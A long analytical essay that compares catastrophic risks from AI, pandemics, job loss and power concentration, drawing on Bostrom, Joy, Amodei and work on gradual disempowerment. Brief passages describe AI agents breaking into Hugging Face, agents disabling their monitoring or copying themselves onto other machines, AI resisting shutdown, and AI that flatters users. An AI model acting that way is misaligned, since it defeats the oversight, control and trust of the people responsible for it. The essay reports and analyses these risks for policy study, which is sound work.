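One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore risks whose probability is below some threshold. If we ignore every risk with less than a 2% chance a year, AI and epidemics both drop out of the table, and job loss comes first. Some people may reason roughly this way when they dismiss extinction as speculative and worry about job loss.

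But the result depends on whether we apply the 2% threshold to each year or to the whole period. A 1.5% yearly chance of an epidemic adds up to a 69% chance of at least one by 2100, which few people would ignore. If we apply the threshold to the whole period, epidemics count again and so does the experts' 3% estimate for AI, which puts AI first again. The superforecasters' 0.38% would still be excluded. A yearly threshold of 2% would also imply that most households shouldn't insure against fire. A much lower threshold, such as one in a billion, is easier to defend.

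### What can people fix?

Beliefs about solutions can matter as much as beliefs about danger. Yampolskiy thinks no one can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. He compares the task to writing the most complex software ever with no bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more. If he is right, more research on control can't solve the problem, and the sensible policy is not to build such a system. LeCun expects gradual engineering to keep the danger manageable, in which case special funding would add little. They disagree sharply about the danger, yet both views give a donor a reason not to fund research on control. The case for that research is strongest if the problem is hard but solvable.

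Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless regulators find faster ways to test new drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

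Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They don't rank the dangers, but a ranking that follows from their view would put protection against misuse first, including pandemic defences and cybersecurity, because these help even when criminals have their own powerful model. Adapting work and public institutions would come next. Loss of control would stay on the list, but alignment research wouldn't be the top priority for new funding.

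The argument about pace is stronger for some risks than for others. An insurer has to reorganise its claims department before it can replace the staff, and regulators or unions may slow it down further. OpenAI's agents didn't have to wait for institutions to adapt before breaking into Hugging Face, and a terrorist wouldn't either. Slow institutions could therefore delay mass job loss but do little to delay an attack, and they could make the response to an attack worse.

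Informed people also disagree about whether AI can automate its own research. If it did, its capabilities could improve much faster than institutions can reform. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. That is useful evidence against an imminent runaway loop of self-improvement, though METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

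### Professions and interests

People's views on AI risk vary with their jobs. Field surveyed 111 AI specialists and found two clusters of opinion, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. However, only about ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and only 10% of the people Field contacted took part.

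The least worried specialists also knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. About 63% of all participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that agents will resist shutdown whatever their goals, or had only heard of it. Field concludes that explaining such ideas better should be the first priority. But the sceptics in the 2023 study typically spent 80 hours on the arguments, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

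Selection could explain much of the pattern. People who already worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, just as people who fear pandemics are more likely to go into biosecurity. Agreement among safety researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though that doesn't make them wrong. Selection also affected the 2023 study. Its organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the study is good evidence that such disagreements persist, but not of how common they are. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants.

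Friends and colleagues also influence people's views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust than conformity, because when someone whose judgement you respect changes their mind, it suggests there is new evidence.

Critics also accuse each other of serving commercial interests. An editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of all-powerful AI benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the editorial dismissed the concerns of leading scientists without comparable expertise behind it, and that a danger this large deserves serious attention even if it is far from proven.

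Companies do have commercial motives, but these could lead them either to warn about superhuman AI, which may impress investors, or to offer reassurances, which may keep regulators away. Altman's optimism about jobs suits a company that sells automation, while a safety researcher's grants may depend on people staying worried. A statement is more informative when it could harm the speaker's interests. For example, the 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* earn their living from the work they warned about.

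## How does each problem affect the others?

One danger can make another more or less likely, though most rankings list each danger separately. A race between AI companies could raise the risk of both bioterrorism and losing control of AI, and mass job loss could help a small group take power. Data support some of these links, but nobody has tested others.

### AI and biology

AI could help both attackers and defenders in biology. The studies of novices gave only mixed evidence that it helps attackers.

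On the defensive side, AI could help spot an outbreak sooner by detecting unusual patterns in waste water or hospital records. If infections double every five days, a warning 20 days earlier reaches health officials when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. AI could also design vaccines faster, but design is rarely the slowest step. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. AI would have to shorten trials and manufacturing to make vaccines available much sooner.

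Attackers may also benefit from AI sooner, because slow institutions hold back only the defenders. AI could therefore plausibly favour attackers for a few years even if it eventually helps defenders more, but the net effect is unknown.

Bioterrorism also overlaps with loss of control, because a pathogen is one of the weapons that an AI system acting against people could use.

### Competition and testing

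A company that tests a model for two months may lose customers to a rival that tests for one. Suppose each day of testing catches the same fraction of the remaining dangerous faults, and 60 days catches 90% of the total. Thirty days would catch only 68%, so about three times as many would get through. Hurrying would increase the risks of both bioterrorism and AI misbehavior, because some of those faults might let a terrorist get advice on viruses from the model, and others might lead an agent to disable its monitoring.

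The evidence for this link is mostly testimony. Experts in the Delphi study rated competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks, and industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, two researchers say that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Competition may not be the reason, since a company might also think internal use is safe enough. Despite the competition, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the incidents of the summer.

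Rivalry between countries has more clearly hindered efforts to restrain AI development. In September, Amodei called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected new restrictions, saying they would benefit China, and that Chinese officials described the proposal as an American attempt to hold their country back.

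A minimum testing period would keep companies from gaining an advantage by testing less. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a law requiring companies to wait 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before using a substantially more capable model, even internally. The wait would begin when the developer files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Such a rule could reduce every danger that tests can detect, but it would do little about job loss, and a national law wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

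### From job loss to loss of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and workers can strike. Governments that rely on taxes from workers have a reason to keep them educated and productive. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

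AI could weaken each kind of leverage citizens have over their government, including the power to strike. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce its need for willing soldiers. Carlini (2025) points out in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that a person paid to spy on dissidents may find the work wrong and leak it to the press, while an AI system built to comply never will. Elections could continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

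All of this could happen without anyone conspiring, because competition pushes companies to replace their staff, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Companies may also stop training people for work they expect to automate. That would leave fewer people able to check what AI does, so the weak entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI could eventually make loss of control more likely too.

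Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are well off but have little say over the economy or the state. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

Fixing one part of the problem can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI to pay everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens.

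### Evidence from taxes and oil

The claim about taxes rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If the government taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, it collects 32. If automation then raises output to 112 but cuts total wages to 45, owners receive 67 and the government collects 31.4, even though output is 12% higher.

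*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this effect in the European Union. In its main scenario, further automation of public services worsens the finances of the EU as a whole and of all but two member states, because the lost tax revenue exceeds the savings on staff. The model leaves out any fall in employment, which would worsen public finances further. It also leaves out government responses, such as raising taxes on capital.

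"Rentier states", which get most of their income from resources such as oil, provide evidence on how governments treat citizens whose taxes they don't need. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Masi et al. (2024) find that resource income weakens a state's ability to raise taxes only where institutions don't constrain its leaders. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery hasn't fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana.

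The comparison with oil suggests that established democracies might withstand the change better than dictatorships. But it could be too reassuring, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Nobody knows exactly which kinds of leverage matter because, as *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* notes, there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

*Position* (2026) uses the rentier comparison to argue for taxing AI now, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. It overstates the case by describing most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that claim. Voters will find it easier to win a share of AI's profits while companies and governments still need their work.

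### The critics of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Wages might vanish, but the income would go to the owners of companies and data centres. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would also have a strong interest in keeping control, and they would have reliable AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it.

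On this view, the convincing versions of the scenario turn into one of two familiar dangers, AI systems having the wrong goals or a small group of people ending up with the power. The essay's guess is that a third possibility, in which AI does what people want but all humans lose power, is about a tenth as likely as either.

In the strongest case for that third possibility, many companies compete, and AI systems are slightly unreliable but do not seek power. Owners who let such systems pursue worthless projects might grow richer than more careful owners, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. People would keep buying AI that flatters them and ignoring warnings from truthful AI. The essay calls this possible but not convincing, partly because millions of capable AI systems could work on fixing the faults in the meantime.

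I find the objection about owners persuasive, so I would count job loss mainly as a contributor to power concentration. That link is fairly strong, and much stronger than the link between job loss and all of humanity losing control. The difference may not matter much to a person without shares or political connections.

The essay also argues that this work can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond. That is reasonable for research but less so for laws and taxes, because the people who most need protection would be losing their leverage while the evidence accumulated.

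Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback loops that make the danger worse but almost none that hold it back. In reality, people resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811–12 and farm labourers did when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

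Those early protests had little lasting effect on the use of machines, but the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike won contractual limits on the use of AI. It succeeded because studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is most likely to work early, before that leverage is gone.

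### Would job loss lead to unrest and bad policy?

Experiments suggest that fear of losing jobs to AI damages trust in democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI would replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it would create them. In experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, participants who read that AI replaces labour reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future. These experiments measured what people said after reading a text, so they don't show how years of unemployment would affect those attitudes.

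They point towards withdrawal more than revolt, and so does another experiment. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy invented political statements about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But political messages overall made people less willing to sign a petition and reduced support for more extreme petitions. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did.

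Battiston and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and people have become more active since. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development in the November 2026 elections. Fear for jobs contributed to the opposition, but so did worries about electricity and water. McGuire predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election.

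It is harder to say whether a backlash would make policy worse. A county that bans a data centre may just push it into the next county, and the ban does nothing to reduce the risk from pathogens. Voters who mainly want to protect jobs may also get rules about hiring and layoffs while dangerous models go untested. But public pressure could give politicians a reason to regulate AI more broadly. Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey of 24,493 people found majority support for an independent AI regulator in all 11 countries it covered.

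In the same survey, support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought companies no extra profit, and fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Creating jobs might therefore reduce unrest, but it might also reduce pressure for regulation.

Both angry voters and wealthy companies can influence policy. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) warn that inequality caused by AI could threaten democracy through public discontent and elite influence. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's huge need for investment has already given technology companies more interest in shaping the rules that govern them. If these pressures acted together, governments might swing between neglecting AI and regulating it badly, though this is speculation for now.

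### When remedies conflict

Some remedies for one danger make another worse. For example, releasing an AI model for anyone to download and run on their own machines spreads economic power, because small companies and poorer countries can use powerful AI without depending on a few American or Chinese firms. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

A company that restricts access to its technology can watch for suspicious requests and block users, but it also decides who gets the technology and at what price. Tests required by law could also strengthen the leading companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

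The conflict is sharpest for the few models that could help someone make a virus. A government could restrict those and leave the rest open. There is also a case for restricting a model when its danger is uncertain, because a company can open it later but can't recall it once people have downloaded it. That case is weaker if the restriction gives one company a permanent lead.

Slowing AI down could lower the risk of extinction but delay medical advances. Suppose AI would eventually save a million lives a year through better treatments, and a pause delays all of them by a year. A million more people would die because of the pause. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 million ÷ 8 billion). If AI would save ten million lives a year, the pause would have to lower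 the risk by more than 0.125 points. If AI would save a million lives a year and the delay lasted only 90 days, about 250,000 more people would die, and the threshold would be about 0.003 points.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% may find those reductions believable, but someone who puts it at 0.0001% can't, because the reductions are larger than the whole risk. A pause would also make patients wait for nothing if companies spent the year building larger data centres and then caught up quickly.

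A narrower slowdown could avoid much of the conflict. Amodei's second essay on pacing AI includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models under such a limit, but they would wait longer for better ones.

A perfectly obedient AI would still take jobs, and it would also serve a tyrant. Developers could train it to refuse a tyrant's orders, but if it decides for itself which orders are legitimate, it might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. A possible compromise is a system that can decline to do harm but never resists correction, though a tyrant could still retrain it.

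*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after AI is released, from how society uses it and whether people's needs are met.

### Adding up linked risks

These links affect how to combine the risks into a total. If two dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 19% if they are independent, 10% if they always occur together, and 20% if they can never both occur.

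Overlapping definitions cause a similar problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent human disempowerment, broadly defined, can overlap with extinction, since extinct people have no influence. If a list gives a 5% chance of disempowerment and a 3% chance of extinction, the total risk could be 8%, or 5% if the disempowerment figure already includes extinction. The headings in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also overlap.

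A cause shared by two dangers may barely change the total risk but still matter a great deal for priorities. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a reckless race between developers, and that bioterrorism and loss of control each have a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe if the race happens and a 4% chance if it doesn't. Each danger then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.6%, almost the same as if the two were independent. But preventing the race would cut that chance to 7.8%, so a ranking that listed only the two dangers would leave out the most useful thing to work on.

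A problem that worsens another deserves more weight than its direct harm alone would justify. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 27 million Americans will be out of work for ten years. By the life-satisfaction method, this would be as bad as about 788,000 deaths, so the direct expected harm is about 158,000 deaths. Suppose also that this job loss would raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 4% to 10%, and that such a dictatorship would be as bad as 100 million deaths. The overall chance of dictatorship is then 5.2%. Preventing the job loss would lower it to 4% and avert the equivalent of 1.2 million expected deaths, more than seven times the direct harm.

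The inputs are invented, and there is no good data for estimating a number like the rise from 4% to 10%. The estimate should also count only the part of the rise that unemployment causes. Very capable AI could cause both mass unemployment and dictatorship, so the two might occur together even if neither caused the other. If half of the rise came from the AI itself, saving the jobs would prevent only 600,000 of those expected deaths.

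The extra weight is for choosing what to work on and shouldn't be added to the total. In this example, dictatorship accounts for 5.2 million expected deaths, including the 1.2 million that job loss adds. The total for both problems is about 5.4 million, and counting the 1.2 million twice would wrongly raise it to nearly 6.6 million. Someone could prevent those 1.2 million deaths either by protecting jobs or by making dictatorship less likely even when jobs disappear, so preventing those deaths counts toward the value of both kinds of work.

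## Do the problems have a common root in technology?

Engineered pandemics, escaped AI systems and automated offices all depend on tools that nobody had a century ago, so some writers blame technology itself. If they are right, acting on technology as a whole might do more good than addressing each danger separately. Other writers trace the same dangers to competition, concentrated ownership or human malice.

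### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a famous early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of atoms. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and large facilities, so only governments have built them. Joy thought the newer technologies would need neither, and warned that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, these technologies could also copy themselves. If a single microbe's numbers doubled every day, there would be about a billion after a month.

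Joy also noted that governments had developed most of the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing these technologies to sell. A government can close its own weapons laboratory more easily than it can close a profitable industry.

His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from atoms, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. He also thought self-copying inside computer networks could at worst take down a network, but AI agents that copy themselves onto other machines are now a standard part of loss-of-control scenarios. The novices' low success rate in the Active Site trial suggests that knowledge alone still isn't enough to make a biological weapon.

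### Drawing from the urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology can't be un-invented. If one major invention in 1,000 were a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in the next 1,000 would be 63%.

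Nuclear physics illustrates the role of luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of metal, some glass and a battery would be enough to make one. Millions of people, including any inventive science student, could then destroy a city, and some of them would.

Whether a technology destroys civilisation also depends on the society that invents it. Bostrom thinks ours is vulnerable because of its "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, which is why murder persists everywhere. No authority can make countries cooperate when vital security interests are at stake, so some still have nuclear weapons after decades of disarmament talks. People's motives vary so widely that a few, such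 as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, will attempt mass murder even at great cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves that condition. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity (1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

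Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and the last column of the table matches each with a danger from this comparison. He himself gives a race to build superintelligent AI as an example of type 2a, but the other matches are looser.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example | Closest danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials | Bioterrorism |
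| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something hugely destructive | Whichever superpower strikes first can safely destroy the other | A reckless AI race |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | The climate warms by 15–20°C instead of about 3°C | Replacing workers with AI |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and even careful people go ahead | A physics experiment converts the planet into "strange matter" | An AI system with wrong goals that nobody detects |

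Job loss is the weakest match, since even very high unemployment might not amount to devastation in Bostrom's sense. Experts have made the kind of mistake that Type 0 describes. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would have a force of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual force was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute.

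The types need different remedies. Better policing might stop a terrorist, but not two superpowers from attacking each other. Bostrom mainly blames the way people govern themselves, though his urn metaphor makes technology look like the main cause. He traces the "root cause" of the vulnerability to two gaps in government: the inability to stop every small group and the inability to resolve the gravest conflicts between countries.

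### AI as the common cause

A narrower version of the claim is that AI is the common root. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* traces five kinds of risk to a single cause, AI that he imagines as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worries that this AI could have hostile goals, enable terrorism, cause mass unemployment, or help a dictator or company seize power, and that very rapid change could have harmful side effects, such as many people becoming addicted to AI.

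Amodei quotes Joy and updates the warning about individuals. Today, few virologists want to commit mass murder, and would-be mass murderers rarely have a virologist's skills. Amodei fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by offering those skills to anyone. Righetti estimates that trained biologists are about ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an attack, which casts some doubt on that correlation. If biologists are more likely to try because an attack looks more achievable to them, AI could increase the number of people who try as well as the number who succeed.

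80,000 Hours makes a similar argument in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, and AI could contribute to all three problems at the top of its list.

A shared cause doesn't guarantee a shared remedy, however. Amodei recommends filters that block dangerous answers to prevent bioterrorism, denying China advanced chips to prevent dictatorship, and progressive taxation to address job loss. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. But the filters wouldn't help people who lose their jobs, nor would the taxes prevent bioterrorism. Building such AI more slowly, or not at all, would reduce all five risks, but in January Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

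### Competition, ownership and malice

Amodei blames competition. He argues that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Trillions of dollars a year are at stake, and he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. On this account, competition is a deeper cause of the problems than the technology. Quartz notes that Amodei is helping to lead the gold rush he describes.

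The history of the atomic bomb is good evidence for blaming competition. In *The Invisible Future*, the technologist John Seely Brown replies to Joy and recalls that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to urge "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action". The US government built the bomb in response, and many of the scientists justified their work by saying that Germany might get there first. They kept working after Germany's defeat. Joy blamed the newer dangers on competition too, along with "our habits, our desires, our economic system".

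Other writers put more weight on who owns the technology. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology benefits most people only when workers and voters have enough power to claim a share. Amodei has a related worry about AI. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American output in the late nineteenth century, a share that would be around $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effects had occurred.

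A fourth view emphasizes human character. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, answered that people could live happily with the new technologies if they worked humbly, sought the truth and loved each other. But he predicted that "we'll muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

### Removing each cause in turn

We can test these accounts by asking whether the problem would go away if each supposed root were removed. The answers in the table are rough judgements.

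| Problem | No modern technology | Full cooperation between companies and countries | Shared ownership and strong democracy | Nobody wants to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | Worse | Smaller | Little change | No change |
| Bioterrorism | Almost gone | Smaller | Little change | Gone |
| Loss of control | Gone | Smaller | Perhaps smaller | Remains |
| AI-driven job loss | Gone, along with AI's benefits | Perhaps slower | Remains, but does less harm | Remains |
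| Nuclear war | Gone | Almost gone | Smaller | Smaller, but fear and accidents remain |
| Power concentration | Remains in older forms | Could get worse | Mostly gone | Smaller |

Natural pandemics are the clearest counterexample to the idea that these problems all come from technology. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, long before modern laboratories existed. Air travel now spreads diseases faster, but people also have vaccines and antibiotics.

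Job loss would not occur without the technology, but it happens because the technology works well. Amodei points out that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that farming now employs only a few per cent of workers. A ban on tractors would have saved those jobs, but it would also have kept most people doing farm work. Shared ownership could replace lost pay without a ban, but it could not replace the purpose and status that work gives people.

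The danger of nuclear war has changed much more than the technology. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows its estimate of the danger on the Doomsday Clock. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, it moved the clock back to 17 minutes before midnight, though the two superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads. By 2000 the clock stood at nine minutes, partly because India and Pakistan had joined the nuclear powers. The clock reflects the judgement of a group of experts, and some scholars think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. But few would dispute that a friendlier Soviet government made the same weapons less dangerous.

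Technology affected the danger too, and sometimes reduced it. Bostrom describes how, by the mid-1960s, submarines that an enemy had little chance of finding gave both superpowers a reliable way to retaliate. A surprise attack then made much less sense. Better sensors and drones could now make retaliation less certain, especially for countries with small arsenals.

The table lists several ways to remove the same problem because most of these dangers need more than one condition. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, and goes out if any of them is missing. Bioterrorism similarly needs both a usable weapon and someone who wants to use it, so arguing over which is the real root is pointless. Someone choosing where to act needs to know which condition people can change, and what they would have to spend or give up to change it.

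Malice is hard to change, and reducing it might help less than it seems. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would lower the risk from a type 1 technology by only 5% or 10%. Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause devastation is somewhere between one and a million, and is equally likely to fall within each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of less than a third of one step, so it lowers the risk by about five percentage points. In Righetti's model, by contrast, halving the share of capable people who would attempt an attack roughly halves expected deaths, because attacks are rare and separate. Reducing malice is therefore more useful while weapons are still difficult to make.

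Removing only AI would eliminate AI-driven job loss and the loss of control over AI, but only part of the other risks. In Righetti's scenario, the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic would fall back to 0.15%. Based on expert estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, between a third and 70% of this century's catastrophic risk would remain without AI. The share could be higher, because AI might also have helped prevent some of the other catastrophes.

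### Favouring protective technologies

Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, because a slightly lower price for nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He would promote air filters and systems for detecting outbreaks.

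Delaying dangerous tools and speeding up defences can help even if people eventually invent everything they can, because the order and timing of inventions matter. Suppose a dangerous tool will arrive in 2030 and a complete defence against it in 2035, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between, or 4.9% in total. If governments delay the tool by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the gap shrinks to one year and the total risk falls by about four-fifths, to 1%.

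Joy rejected defensive "shields" because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He was thinking of proposals like a swarm of tiny machines that would patrol the natural world for harmful replicators but might attack living things by mistake. His objection applies much less to masks, ultraviolet lamps and waste-water testing, which can hardly cause a catastrophe.

A more serious difficulty is that many technologies can both protect and endanger people. An AI model that designs vaccines may also help someone design a virus, so a funder can't simply speed up one use and slow down the other. Defences may also never catch up with attacks. Amodei expects little from biological defences for now, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders might keep up if they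 invest enough. The weakness of biological defences gives a funder some reason to work on preventing biological attacks as well as surviving them.

### Giving a technology up

Joy preferred relinquishment, his term for not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. American officials had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. An international ban followed in 1972.

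The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its programme. Joy accepted that compliance would be even harder to check for commercial technologies. Inspectors would need access to companies' secrets and would have to distinguish forbidden research from legitimate work that looks much the same.

Relinquishment is most promising for a specific technology that nobody has built yet and few people need. A good candidate is "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. Existing organisms might be unable to digest mirror organisms, which could then spread without limit. In 2024 prominent scientists warned against creating mirror life, in a letter that accompanied a report on its feasibility. According to the report, mirror bacteria could plausibly be one to a few decades away. Giving up mirror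 life would sacrifice little, because its known benefits are modest, such as medicines that last longer in the body.

Giving up advanced AI would mean losing far more, and many companies are already building it. In his January essay, Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to hold back authoritarian countries for a few years, which would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that this amounted to committing to a race while ruling out most ways of slowing down. By September, Amodei was calling for companies to pace development of the most advanced AI, so his view of what is feasible seems to have changed within the year.

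### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom doubts that either approach would be enough in general. He thinks that stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, and that delaying one invention doesn't help with a danger nobody foresees. He concludes that reliable protection would require governments that can intercept almost any individual attack and an authority that can resolve the worst conflicts between countries.

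Bostrom illustrates the policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom suggests that this could become affordable, at about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people that is $1.1 trillion a year, more than 1,000 times current spending on AI alignment and control. He thinks savings from lower crime might cover the cost.

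Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would use a weapon of mass destruction. If the system catches 99% of them and flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will flag 8 million innocent people, about 1,000 for every real attacker, and still miss 80 attackers. The world could survive those 80 if each could only destroy a building, but perhaps not if any of them could release a virus that kills billions.

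The larger drawback is political, because a government that could watch everyone could also find and silence every opponent. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system would help despots. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, there might be no other country left to try something better. Amodei also warns that overreacting to terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state", and he wants an outright ban on using AI for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens.

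Bostrom replies that building such a system would take years, while the warning before a disaster might come only days ahead, so he considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He himself calls this idea "turnkey totalitarianism". Independent groups could each hold a veto over the system's use, but a later government might remove those vetoes.

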